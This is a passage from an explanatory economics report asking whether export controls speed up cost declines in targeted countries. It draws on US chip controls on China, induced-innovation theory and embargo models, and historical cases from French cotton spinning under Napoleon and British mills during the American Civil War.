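# Do Export Controls Speed Up Cost Declines in the Country They Target?

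## What export controls are meant to do and what it would mean for them to backfire

An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of listed goods, software or know-how to certain buyers or countries, or allows it only under licence. The country that imposes the rule is the sender, and the country it applies to is the target. Export controls date back to at least the eighteenth century, when Britain banned the export of textile machinery. Several prominent Americans, encouraged by Alexander Hamilton, tried to get round the ban and build up manufacturing at home (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*, 2021).

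A country targeted by export controls may start making what it can no longer buy, or learn to do more with less. Economists call this induced innovation, meaning innovation that happens because an input has become scarce or expensive. It does not always happen, and much depends on how easily the country can replace what it has lost. Where it does happen, the control may lose its effect early and may even leave the country stronger than before.

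### How licensing works

Most of the dispute today concerns American controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. A US firm that wants to sell such a product abroad looks it up on the Commerce Control List, which gives each item a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. Whether the sale needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If it does, the firm applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may also review the application, and Fergusson and colleagues explain that these departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. Disagreements go up through three levels of committee and can reach the president.

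How much a license requirement restricts exports depends a good deal on the reviewers' starting position. Some lawyers regard a "presumption of denial" as effectively a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). Case-by-case review gives the exporter a real chance of approval, usually with conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 AI chip to case-by-case review for buyers in China, provided, among other conditions, that shipments there stay below half of what US customers receive.

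The Commerce Department also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations to which controlled exports need a licence. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Restrictions Imposed on 36 Entities* describes a round of listings in which the licence requirement covered every item under the export regulations, with a presumption of denial. A listed firm could therefore lose products that unlisted firms still bought freely.

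Export controls achieve little if the buyer can get the same thing from another country. The United States and its European allies therefore set up CoCom in 1949, a committee to coordinate Western export controls on communist countries. It dissolved in 1994, and members of its looser successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, cannot veto one another's sales. *Export Controls* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the United States was the only member concerned about China acquiring chipmaking equipment.

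### Why senders usually aim at delay

Few countries that impose export controls expect to withhold a technology forever. The National Academies' *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* (1987) described CoCom's fundamental objective as denying the Soviet bloc the latest Western technology, "or at least to delay" its access. Delay was the more realistic aim because advanced technology had already spread to many producers, some of them outside CoCom. The panel also pointed out that export controls do nothing about espionage, which accounted for a high proportion of the successful Soviet acquisitions. The later record on weapons technology is similar. CISSM (2023), a research centre at the University of Maryland, concluded that denial slowed determined states but rarely stopped them, and that it spurred them to develop their own technology.

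Delay can still be useful because the frontier, the best performance or lowest cost reached anywhere at a given time, keeps moving, so a country that reaches each advance four years late stays four years behind. GAO found that US practice in the early 2000s was to keep Chinese chipmaking at least two generations, or about three to four years, behind the state of the art. The departments concerned objected that this had never been the goal of policy, although the Commerce Department's comments described a two-generation limit on certain exports. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, dropped the idea of staying "a couple of generations ahead" in chips and called for as large a lead as possible. That larger lead can also be measured in years.

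The natural measure of a control's success is therefore its shelf life, the time from the start of the control until the target can afford the capability without the controlled import. Affordability matters because a government can often build one of almost anything at ruinous expense. A control's usefulness ends through the target's cost decline, the fall over time in what it costs the target to produce the capability without the import.

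### Three claims that travel under one name

People who say that an export control has backfired may mean that the target country is trying harder to make the restricted goods itself, that the control lost its effect sooner than the country imposing it had planned, or that the target has ended up further ahead than it would have been under open trade. Only the third is a full backfire, and evidence of the first two does not establish it.

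Whether an export control backfires depends on when the target would have made its own affordable machine without the control, which nobody observes. Suppose a sender bans sales of a certain machine and expects the target to need ten years to make an affordable one, but the target doubles its research budget and does it in six. The control stopped holding the target back four years earlier than the sender expected, but it may still have caused a delay. If the target had kept buying foreign machines, its engineers might have learned from the imports and from the foreign technicians who serviced them, and produced an affordable version in five years. In that case the control delayed the target by a year. Alternatively, domestic makers might have found no customers while better foreign machines were on sale, and needed nine years. In that case the control brought the target's machine forward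 by three years, which is a full backfire.

Even so, the target went without for six years. A sender that needed only those six years might think it a fair bargain.

### Who thinks what

American officials have mostly held that controls keep the target years behind. When Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, released phones with advanced Chinese-made chips, Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, said the chip was "years behind what we have in the United States". Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a Washington think tank, contrasts this with the view in Beijing, where officials cited the same phones as early evidence that China was innovating its way past the controls. An analyst in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues more cautiously that even with chip smuggling at its current level, the controls add a large cost to China's AI development.

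People in this camp see disappointing results as a reason to tighten controls. In *The Lithography Loophole*, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) blame China's progress on its freedom to buy and upgrade older lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, and they want limits on sales and servicing. Tim Scott, chairman of the US Senate Banking Committee, took a similar view in December, saying that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

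The witness that day, Jensen Huang, is the best-known advocate of the opposite view, that controls build the sender's future competitors. He runs Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. In May 2025 he said "Export control was a failure". Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had by then fallen from 95% to 50% in about four years, according to *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025). A year later, in Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, he described Huawei as "flourishing in our absence" and competing with American firms abroad. He does not ask for unrestricted trade. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the senators that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than anyone else. The head of ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced lithography machines, has also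 warned that tighter curbs will push China to create rival tools, according to *ASML CEO says tighter curbs to push China toward creating competing tools* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, the think tank CSIS (Center for Strategic and International Studies) described the reasoning behind this view as critics presented it in 2022. Chinese chip designers could not win customers because their chips were worse than Nvidia's, and could not improve their chips because they had too few customers. Critics argued that the ban would bring them customers, and with them revenue, scale and learning by doing, the fall in unit cost that comes with accumulated production. Some scholars also worry that restricting a technology can spur the breakthroughs that the country imposing the restriction wants to prevent, including Jaya Wen, whose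 research is described in *How US Trade Sanctions Fueled China's Innovation Surge* (Blanding and Wen, 2026).

Nvidia and ASML lose sales because of the controls, and officials have a policy to defend, so both sides have a stake in the argument. The larger problem is that the facts each side prefers to cite do not rule out the other's view. A Chinese chip that is years behind an American one may still be better than anything China would have made under open trade. Huawei might also have become a serious rival even if Nvidia had stayed in the market.

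Others hold that controls can only delay the target country. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that they can delay China but cannot secure lasting US leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. The National Academies panel gave much the same advice about the Soviet Union, recommending withholding technologies useful in military systems while continuing to out-innovate the other side. This view is compatible with much of what the other two camps believe, but sets a lower standard for success.

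### Three tests, and what counts as evidence

Three questions help determine whether export controls have backfired: did the target country put more effort into innovation, did its own costs or quality improve, and was that improvement faster than it would have been with continued access to the restricted exports?

Research spending and patents indicate how much effort a country or firm is making. A patented idea may never become a product. Huawei's 2022 patent filing on extreme ultraviolet lithography, the most advanced way of printing chips, is decent evidence that its engineers were working on the problem, but no evidence that they had a working machine.

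Results show up in unit cost, performance and yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. Yield deserves more attention than it gets. Suppose a finished wafer costs $10,000 and holds 100 chips. If 80 of them work, each good chip costs $125. If only 40 work, each costs $250, though it may perform identically in a phone. That is why one side of the debate could see a new Chinese phone as a success while the other sees a chip that costs too much to make. Much of the cost of an AI model is compute, the amount of calculation available for training or running it, so the measure to watch is how much compute a given level of performance takes.

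Firms can increase their research effort for years without getting matching results. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese makers of chipmaking equipment grew very rapidly from 2015 onwards. Yet in 2023 Chinese firms supplied only about a tenth of the equipment that chipmakers in China bought, and almost all of it was for older generations of chip. A country can also lower its costs and still fall behind. If the target's costs drop by 10% a year while costs at the frontier drop by 20%, the second test is met but the gap still widens.

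### The missing comparison

The last of the three tests is the hardest because it requires estimating what would have happened in the target country without the control. Comparing the country before and after the control isn't enough, since many targets were already trying to end their reliance on imports. China's government called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors in 2006. Its 2015 roadmap set targets for domestic firms to supply half of the country's lithography machines for one older class of chip by 2020, and to make extreme ultraviolet machines before 2030. The modern run of US chip controls began only in April 2018, with restrictions on the telecoms firm ZTE. China's scientific base was shifting too. *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) traces the research behind Chinese patents from 2000 to 2025. By 2025, those patents were more likely to draw on Chinese science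 than on any other country's. Attributing all of China's progress since 2018 to the controls would therefore overstate their effect, because a good deal of it was already under way.

Open trade can also help a country catch up quickly. In 1986 the smallest features on Chinese chips measured 5 microns, against 1 micron in the United States. By 2001 the figures were 0.18 and 0.13, and GAO estimated that China's lag had shrunk from seven to ten years to two or less. GAO attributed this directly to European, Japanese and American chipmakers operating in China, at a time when the US government approved most licences for chipmaking equipment. CSIS also cites solar cells and electric cars, where China became the leader without US export controls to spur it. As CSIS acknowledges, these examples do not prove that controls would have stopped China in those industries, but they make it unsafe to assume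 that a target with open access would have made no progress.

Difference-in-differences can estimate a counterfactual by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. In a hypothetical case, firms that lost a foreign supplier filed 10 patents a year before the control and 16 after it, a rise of 6. Similar firms that kept their suppliers went from 8 to 12, a rise of 4. The estimated effect of the control is the difference, 2 patents a year. The affected firms would probably have added the other 4 without the control.

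The method assumes that the two groups would have moved in parallel without the export control. Researchers cannot observe that, but they can check whether the groups moved in parallel before it. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025), a study of tariffs and patent filings, checked this over the 20 months before the US tariffs on China took effect.

Export controls can also change the behaviour of firms in the comparison group. In 2019 the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC began removing American suppliers from its production, which CSIS says occupied more than 800 people full time at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant US control applied to YMTC at that point, but its managers had seen what happened to ZTE. Treating YMTC as unaffected would subtract its extra effort from the estimate and so understate the response to the controls. An estimate can also be too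 high. If a government moves research money from firms that kept their suppliers to firms that lost theirs, research falls in one group as it rises in the other, and the estimated effect would be large even though the country as a whole is doing no more research than before.

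## Why losing an input can speed up innovation or slow it down

Economists usually trace the idea that shortages cause invention to John Hicks. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), Hicks argued that a change in the relative prices of labour, machines and other inputs spurs invention, and that the inventions will be "directed to economizing the use of a factor which has become relatively expensive". He was writing about wages, but the argument also applies to export controls. If imported machine tools become hard to get, a method that gets more work out of each one becomes more valuable.

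But fewer factories will own such a tool, so whoever invents the method has fewer customers for it. Acemoglu (2010), in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?*, quotes Hicks and then points out that scarce labour slows technical progress in the growth models economists use most. Economic historians have often believed the opposite. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that the United States mechanised faster than Britain in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarce and expensive. Either view can be right, depending on the technology.

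### Which way research turns

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu 2002) separates two forces that affect the direction of research. The price effect encourages research into technologies that use scarce inputs, because goods made with those inputs sell for more. The market-size effect encourages research into technologies that use abundant inputs, because those technologies have more users.

The elasticity of substitution determines which force is stronger. It measures how readily producers swap one input for another, as the percentage change in the ratio in which they use the two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. The price effect is stronger when the elasticity is below 1, meaning the inputs are hard to swap, and the market-size effect is stronger when it is above 1.

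In Acemoglu's model, with existing technology held fixed, the relative reward for research that serves an input is proportional to the input's relative supply raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between inputs. If an export control halves the relative supply of an imported input, the relative reward for research on that input doubles when σ is 0.5 (a power of −1) and falls by 29% when σ is 2 (a power of one half).

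A chipmaker that depends on an imported chemical and has no other way to make its chips is in the low-elasticity case, so it has good reason to fund research on using less of the chemical. If an older process works nearly as well without the chemical, the chipmaker will probably switch, and its engineers will work on improving the older process. Research on the missing import then falls, even though the firm may be coping well.

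These results concern only relative rewards. Research on a scarce input can increase because scientists have moved from other projects, without any increase in total research.

### When scarcity produces more innovation

Acemoglu's 2010 paper is about the level of technology, meaning how advanced a technology a supplier chooses to develop when more advanced versions cost more to create. Acemoglu examines how that choice changes when one input becomes scarcer and the others stay fixed. The scarce input in the paper is labour, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the input being labour.

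Scarcity of an input encourages a technological advance if the advance lowers the input's marginal product (the extra output from one more unit of it), and discourages the advance if it raises that marginal product. The supplier keeps improving the technology until the gain from a further step no longer covers its cost, so the supplier goes further if losing some of the input makes that gain larger. This happens exactly when the advance lowers the input's marginal product, because the same cross-derivative of output describes both effects.

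When a factory loses access to imported etching machines, the incentive to improve domestic ones grows, because a better domestic machine makes an additional imported one worth less. But the incentive to improve software that runs only on the imported machines shrinks, because better software makes each of those machines more valuable and the country now has fewer of them.

It is an open question how often scarcity encourages innovation. In the standard textbook production function, called Cobb-Douglas, output is a product of inputs each raised to a fixed power. Technical advance then always raises the marginal product of every input, so scarcity of an input always discourages technical advance. In models where machines take over tasks from workers, scarcity tends to encourage it. Acemoglu cites work by David Popp and others on energy prices, which appear to have steered innovation, but he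 regards the evidence as inconclusive.

The effect of losing an input can also differ between industries in the same country. When labour becomes scarce across the economy, for example, some industries may innovate more and others less. Comparing industries can therefore overstate the effect of a control, just as comparing firms can when research money moves between them.

Even where scarcity brings more advanced technology, the country may not be better off. In a competitive economy where firms capture all the benefits of their choices, they already use the technology that gives the most output after costs. A shortage can push them to a different technology, but they would have adopted it already if it had been better at the old level of supply. A shortage can leave the country better off only if something was holding technology back, such as knowledge that other firms can use without paying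 for it, or a supplier with enough market power to stop improving too early. Critics of the US chip controls expect the controls to bring Chinese designers the customers they lacked, so they are claiming that something of this kind was holding China back.

In one of Acemoglu's numerical examples, a minimum wage 25% above the market wage cuts employment by almost half and raises the index of technology from 0.75 to 0.80. Acemoglu notes that net output can fall even when technology improves this way, because fewer people are working.

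### An illustration with a single input

Suppose output depends on one controlled input. Let K be the amount of that input and A its efficiency, so the country has x = AK effective units and output is f(x). Doubling the efficiency of 100 machines then has the same effect as owning 200. Each additional effective unit raises output, but by less than the one before.

One more unit of K adds A f′(x) to output. When A rises, that amount changes at the rate

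f′(x) + x f″(x).

By Acemoglu's condition, scarcity of K encourages raising A only if this expression is negative. The first term is positive and the second is negative, so the condition becomes

−x f″(x) / f′(x) > 1.

The ratio on the left is the percentage by which the value of an extra effective unit falls when x grows by 1%. A shortage of K leaves fewer units to improve, which lowers the reward for efficiency in proportion, but it also makes each effective unit worth more, which raises the reward. The second effect outweighs the first only if returns diminish quickly enough for the ratio to exceed 1.

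Logarithmic returns are on the boundary. If f(x) = ln x, then f′(x) = 1/x and f″(x) = −1/x², so the ratio is 1 at every level of x. The function f(x) = −x^(−a), with a positive, meets the condition. Its first derivative is a x^(−a−1) and its second is −a(a + 1) x^(−a−2), so the ratio is 1 + a. Its negative values can represent a shortfall that shrinks towards zero, as the error of an AI model does with more training compute. Adding a constant to make output positive doesn't change the ratio.

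The table shows the gain from a 10% improvement in efficiency, starting from A = 1, before and after an export control cuts the input from 4 units to 2.

| Output f(x) | −x f″(x)/f′(x) | Gain when K = 4 | Gain when K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.069 |
| ln x | 1 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| −1/x | 2 | 0.023 | 0.045 |

With square-root returns the control weakens the case for efficiency research. With −1/x it doubles the payoff.

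But even in the last row, the country ends up with less output. The innovator raises A until the gain from a further improvement, K f′(AK), equals its rising cost. If K fell and A rose enough to keep AK unchanged, the gain would be smaller because K is smaller, and the cost would be higher because A is higher. The innovator would therefore stop before A rose that far. So higher efficiency makes up for only part of the lost input, unless the control also makes research cheaper or brings in new money for it.

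The illustration leaves out every other input. Acemoglu's closest case includes a second input, with constant returns to the two together. The technology in this case makes the scarce input more efficient. Scarcity encourages that technology only if the ratio of the scarce input's earnings to the other input's is below (1 − σ)/σ, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. The limit is 1 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 0.25 at 0.8, and at 1 or above scarcity never encourages the technology. When an input is hard to replace, a shortage raises its share of earnings. A moderate shortage can therefore encourage economising on the input while a severe one discourages it, because a country with almost none of the input has little left to make more efficient.

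### What an embargo adds

In these models, nobody can make more of the scarce input. That assumption is reasonable for labour, but a country that loses access to foreign machines can try to build its own, and the export control changes its incentives to do so.

Most directly, an export control reserves part of the home market for local suppliers. New orders pay for their research and bring complaints that their engineers can act on. But the suppliers also face less competition, which can slow innovation. In *Innovation and Trade Policy in a Globalized World*, Akcigit, Ates and Impullitti found that tariff protection helps a country only in the very short run, and only if others do not retaliate. Over longer periods it causes large losses, partly because foreign competition had been pushing domestic firms to innovate. It is hard to say in advance whether the added customers or the reduced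 competition will matter more under an export control.

Sales also bring learning by doing, which even the threat of an embargo can affect. Arad and Hillman (1979), in *Embargo threat, learning and departure from comparative advantage*, studied a small country that can import a good freely today but may face an embargo later. Making the good at home costs more than importing it, but each unit made today lowers future production costs. They assumed that learning would never bring the home cost below the world price, to rule out the usual infant-industry argument, in which a country protects a young industry until it can compete.

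Without the threat of an embargo, the country should make none of the good. If the threat is serious enough, it should accept a sure loss now in return for lower costs if the embargo comes. For example, if home production costs 150 a unit and imports cost 100, each unit made at home loses 50. If the experience from that unit would save 200 under an embargo, production is worthwhile once the chance of an embargo exceeds 25%, ignoring discounting and risk aversion. A more likely embargo justifies more learning, and so does higher current income, because a richer country will give up more now to insure itself against an embargo.

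Private firms won't produce at home on their own, because they would lose money today and, in Arad and Hillman's model, could expect no better than zero profit later. The government therefore has to pay a subsidy equal to the gap between the home cost and the import price. Arad and Hillman gave the example of Israel, which had built the Kfir fighter-bomber and was deciding whether to build its successor or rely on imports. They also considered the case where importing more makes an embargo more likely. Home production then has the second benefit of reducing that risk.

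The model is useful for judging claims of backfire because in it the target is worse off even though its own costs fall faster than they would with secure access to imports. The target has had to spend money gaining experience as insurance against an embargo. If the embargo never comes, it goes back to importing and has no further use for that experience.

The United States refused to give Australia access to electronic self-protection equipment for fighter aircraft, and Australia spent many years developing a substitute, with some success. The United States eventually granted access, and in 2009 Australia gave up its own research on such equipment for fast jets. In *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology*, Hall and Wylie (2010) conclude that buyers who try to get round a control must expect high costs and uncertain results, though the attempt may put useful pressure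 on the supplier. They say that cause and effect in the Australian case are debatable.

*Tradeable Import Certificates for Strategic Supply Security* (Kranz, 2026) also models this kind of pressure, with a rival threatening a trade crisis to extract a concession. How much the rival can extract depends partly on how reliably other countries can supply the missing goods and on how dependent each side is on the other. A government may therefore pay for domestic production that loses money every year, because that production weakens the rival's bargaining position.

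### What the target loses besides the product

An export control often cuts off both a product and the tools needed to develop a substitute. A firm that wants to replace a foreign chip needs design software and factory equipment, some of which may also be foreign. If it has to replace those first, it starts from a higher cost. It may also learn more slowly, because each experiment takes longer on worse equipment.

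Export controls can reduce firms' research spending in the early years, even when managers want to spend more. Yu, Wang and Zhang's *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* describes how controls initially reduce the quality of imported inputs, shrink firms' business abroad and crowd out research spending, but later push firms to do more research of their own. A study that covers only the first two years could therefore easily find the opposite of one that covers ten.

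Imports also carry knowledge. In *Optimal Trade Policy with International Technology Diffusion* (Bai, Jin and colleagues, 2024), exports can improve the buyer's technology, so a country that benefits from a more productive partner has a reason to tax its exports less. An exporter that fears its partner's progress would have a reason to tax them more. Losing this knowledge can outweigh the other effects of losing an input, as it does in the estimated model in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2026), where US export controls slow technological progress in China.

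Losing a supplier's knowledge hurts a country most if it was learning a lot from its imports. A country that bought finished machines that only the supplier could service loses less knowledge than one whose engineers worked alongside the supplier's.

### Can a sender discourage a rival's research?

Bai, Jin and Lu (2025), in *Technological rivalry and optimal dynamic policy in an open economy*, consider the problem from the perspective of the country imposing the controls. In their model, people in each country choose between producing goods and doing research, and the reward for research is the profit expected from a new idea. A government can therefore try to change how much research its rival does, and in which industries.

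They find that, in the long run, open trade does not change the share of each industry's workers who do research, because foreign customers make a new idea more profitable and foreign competitors reduce its profitability by exactly as much. Trade does move workers, including researchers, into the industries where the country has a comparative advantage, meaning those in which it is relatively most productive. By the same logic, if a country that was relatively bad at making chips lost access to foreign ones, it would move people into chips from industries it was better at. Its chip research would rise, but its total research effort would not, because the additional chip researchers would come from other industries.

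Bai and colleagues show that a tax on exports has two opposing effects on research in the rival country. This tax is the closest thing to an export control in their analysis, though it makes the sender's goods more expensive for the rival without cutting them off. Higher prices today reduce what the rival's people can consume, which makes them less willing to give up present goods for future ones. Interest rates therefore rise, and the future profits from research are worth less. But higher prices also reduce real wages, which makes research cheaper because it is mostly labour. The balance depends on how strongly people want to keep their consumption steady over time. The tax discourages research if that desire is strong, encourages it if the desire is weak, and has no net effect at a point in between.

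If the sender can commit to future taxes, the best path in the one-industry model makes its goods expensive for the rival now and relatively cheaper later, so the rival's researchers expect lower profits by the time their ideas are ready. A government that cannot credibly commit will be tempted to raise the tax again later, so it also subsidises its own research to influence the rival's. This suggests that the effect of an actual control depends on how long people expect it to last. Investors who expect foreign products back in three years have little reason to finance a domestic factory that takes five to build.

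Their work also gives a reason to doubt that an export ban is the natural way to discourage a rival's research. When there are several industries, the sender discourages that research in its own strongest industries by putting higher import tariffs on the rival's goods there, which shrinks the market for the rival's ideas. An export ban instead leaves the rival's firms with a larger market at home.

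The main model makes two assumptions that limit how far it applies to the present dispute. It assumes that the rival's government does not respond, whereas a real one may spend heavily on the restricted industry. It also assumes that knowledge does not pass between countries, which leaves out one of the main ways a control could hold the target back.

### How many years a control lasts

Economic theory leaves the sign of the effect open, but simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much each channel matters. Let R be the target's own cost at the start of the control divided by the cost it can afford. If that cost falls at a continuous rate g, the shelf life of the control is

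T = ln(R) / g.

Suppose the target's own cost starts at 10 times the affordable level. If it falls at a continuous rate of 20% a year, the control lasts ln(10)/0.2 = 11.5 years. If reserved markets, learning and subsidies raise the rate to 30%, the control lasts 7.7 years, almost four years less.

Losing tools can offset much of the effect of a faster cost decline. If the loss doubles the target's starting cost to 20 times the affordable level, and the cost then falls at 30% a year, the control lasts ln(20)/0.3 = 10.0 years. The rate of decline would have to rise from 20% to 26% a year just to cancel the effect of the doubling and keep the control's duration at 11.5 years.

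The formula so far applies when the target country has to reach a fixed cost level, as with a weapon or a computer that only needs to be good enough for a particular job. If the country is trying to match a moving frontier, the required cost also falls, at rate h. The country then closes the gap only at the difference between the two rates, and the formula becomes T = ln(R)/(g − h).

| Starting cost and rate of decline | Required level fixed | Required level falling 15% a year |
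|---|---|---|
| 10 times, 20% a year | 11.5 years | 46 years |
| 10 times, 30% a year | 7.7 years | 15 years |
| 20 times, 30% a year | 10.0 years | 20 years |

A faster decline in the target's cost matters far more when the frontier is moving. Going from a 20% to a 30% annual decline shortens the catch-up time by about 4 years if the frontier is fixed and by about 31 years if it is moving, because the target's gain on the moving frontier triples from 5 points a year to 15. If the frontier cost falls as fast as the target's, the target never catches up. People who disagree about whether a control is failing may have different goals in mind, such as preventing the target from building a working system or preventing it from competing with the best.

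Government money can end a control early even if the target's engineers do nothing differently. If the state is willing to pay twice as much, the target's cost starts at 5 times the affordable level instead of 10. With costs falling 20% a year, the control then lasts 8.0 years, about three and a half years less than it would have otherwise.

Whether costs can plausibly fall 20% or 30% a year depends partly on how quickly production can grow. Suppose unit cost falls by a fifth each time a country doubles its cumulative output, the total number of units it has ever made. Cumulative output would then have to double every 13 months for cost to fall at a continuous 20% a year, and every 9 months for 30%. Reducing cost from 10 times the affordable level to the affordable level through learning alone would take about ten doublings, or more than a thousand times the original cumulative output. A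 reserved home market helps only if it is big enough to support that growth, so small countries and products with few buyers will need another way to cut costs.

Whether a control seems to have backfired can also depend on when someone checks. Suppose that under open trade the target's own cost would have started at 10 times the affordable level and fallen at a continuous rate of 20% a year, while the control doubles the starting cost and raises the rate to 30%. After five years, the target's cost is 4.5 times the affordable level with the control, against 3.7 without it. The two costs become equal just before the end of year seven. By year ten, the target has reached the affordable level under the control, but would still have been about 35% above it under open trade. A study would therefore correctly find that the control had held back the target's own production if done in year five, but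 had brought it forward if done in year ten.

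## Cotton under blockade in France and Britain, and rare earths after 2010

Economic theory doesn't settle whether a country that loses an import will progress faster or slower, so the answer has to come from real cases. The most informative are those in which the loss hit some regions or industries much harder than others for reasons unrelated to their prospects, because the less affected ones can serve as a comparison. Economists have studied three in detail: French cotton spinning during the Napoleonic Wars, British cotton mills during the American Civil War, and manufacturers that used rare earth metals after China restricted exports in 2010. Only the rare earths case involved an export control in the strict sense.

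### French spinning under Napoleon's blockade

In the mid-eighteenth century, the British and French cotton industries were much alike. British inventors then mechanised spinning, and by 1790 Britain had about 18,000 spinning jennies, compared with 900 in France. Britain banned the export of the machines until 1843 and the emigration of skilled workers until 1824. The French government sent spies, subsidised machine builders and paid the wages of at least 100 foreign workers. Even so, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as British yarn did in London when Napoleon closed the Continent's ports to British goods in 1806.

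Napoleon imposed the blockade to weaken Britain rather than to help French spinners, and smugglers evaded it more easily in some regions than in others. Juhász (2018), in *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption*, used these differences to estimate how protection from British yarn affected French spinning. Fighting had disrupted the northern trade routes since 1803, and French troops later guarded the northern coast fairly well, so smugglers had to reach northern France through distant places such as Gothenburg or the Mediterranean. The south stayed much easier to supply, because the British navy controlled the Mediterranean and a Spanish revolt in 1808 opened a route over the Pyrenees.

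In the 2015 version of the paper, Juhász used shipping records to calculate the cheapest route from London to each department, the French administrative district, counting a kilometre by sea as 0.15 kilometres by land. The average distance rose from 379 to 1,055 kilometres. Juhász then compared spinning capacity in 88 departments in 1803 and 1812. This is difference-in-differences, except that every department lost some access to British yarn, so Juhász compared departments that lost more with those that lost less.

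Spinning capacity, measured by the number of mechanical spindles (each of which twists one thread), grew most where British yarn had become hardest to get. A department three quarters of the way up the ranking of losses added more spindles per head than one a quarter of the way up, and the difference was about as large as the average department's total per head in 1812. Across the French Empire, the number of spindles rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million, while mills near the Spanish border went bankrupt. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which depended less on trade with Britain, showed no similar pattern, so it is less likely that the war favoured northern industry in some other way.

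Trade routes returned to normal after the war, but the mills stayed in the north. Each extra spindle that a department had in 1812 because of the blockade was associated with two or three extra in 1840 and five or six in 1887. Departments with more spinning also had higher industrial output per head into the second half of the nineteenth century, but not later. These long-run estimates are less reliable than the wartime ones because they cover fewer departments, and the trade shock predicts 1812 capacity only weakly in this smaller sample.

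French firms put more effort into spinning, but they were adopting a British invention, and Juhász found no shift to newer types of machine. The evidence on costs is indirect. During the blockade, yarn in one northern department sold for two to three times the earlier London price, so French buyers paid heavily for the protection. By 1840, however, mills in areas that had more spinning early on produced more per worker than mills elsewhere, and France had gone from a net importer of cotton goods to a net exporter.

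This is the most favourable of the three cases on the third test, whether progress was faster than it would have been with continued access. The south is a reasonable but imperfect guide to what the north would have done with easier access to British yarn. Northern mills may have taken some customers from southern ones, and post-war tariffs meant that French spinners never faced free trade with Britain. But in 1850 France and Belgium, both inside the blockade, still had more cotton spinning than other countries on the Continent, which suggests that time alone does not explain mechanisation.

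French spinning boomed when France shut out British yarn, so the boom is not a case of a British export control backfiring. Britain's export control was its ban on exporting machinery, which had produced no such boom before the wars. In comments to the American Economic Association, Juhász also warned against using the result to justify protection today, because multinational firms now move technology and people across borders much more easily.

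### British mills without American cotton

Britain grew no cotton, and in 1860 it got 77% of its supply from the American South and 17% from India. After the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union navy blockaded Southern ports, and the British cotton industry's output fell by as much as half. India's share of British cotton imports reached 74% in 1862.

Indian cotton was hard to use. Its small seeds clung to the fibre, and the American saw gin, the standard machine for removing seeds, cut up the fibres. The cotton reached Britain tightly pressed and full of leaf and dirt, some of which dealers had added to increase the weight. Hanlon (2014) asked in *Necessity is the Mother of Invention* whether inventors responded to these problems.

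The British Patent Office sorted every patent into one or more of 146 categories, and Hanlon collected the records from about 1,500 printed pages. Within the category for preparing and spinning fibres, three groups of machines mattered most for Indian cotton: gins, the openers and scutchers that loosened and cleaned the cotton, and carding machines. Hanlon read hundreds of patent abstracts to narrow these groups, keeping, for example, only openers and scutchers that worked on cotton and only carding patents about removing dirt. Hanlon then compared the three groups with the other 19 in the category.

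The three groups' share of these patents rose from about 4–6% before the war to more than 15% during it, peaked in 1863 and fell back to 6% by 1867. Relative to the other groups, their patenting rose to about three and a half times its pre-war level. Because an increase in so few groups could be due to chance, Hanlon repeated the estimate for all 1,540 ways of picking three groups out of 22, and practically none of the others showed as large an increase. Patents whose owners later paid to keep them in force also increased, although that result is weaker under the strictest statistical test.

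Machine makers responded quickly. Dobson & Barlow, a large manufacturer in Bolton, sold no gins just before the war and then introduced four designs in four years. It also took orders to alter at least 1,085 carding machines that mills already owned.

Hanlon estimates that mills wasted 22% of the Indian cotton they used in 1862, compared with 9.6% of other cotton, most of it American. By 1866–68, they wasted between 15.5% and 17.9% of Indian cotton, so the new machines and methods had closed about a third to a half of the gap. The calculation is rough because it attributes the whole rise in waste between 1860 and 1862 to the switch to Indian cotton.

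The price of Indian cotton at first fell sharply relative to American cotton, as its share of the market grew. From October 1862 the relative price recovered, and it stayed at or above its pre-war level for about a decade, even though Indian cotton remained far more plentiful than before. Hanlon attributes this to better machines, which made mills want more Indian cotton. The quoted prices were for fixed grades, so a simple improvement in the crop can't explain the recovery. Brazilian and Egyptian cotton had also become more plentiful relative to American cotton, but inventors paid little attention to these small suppliers, and their relative prices mostly stayed low.

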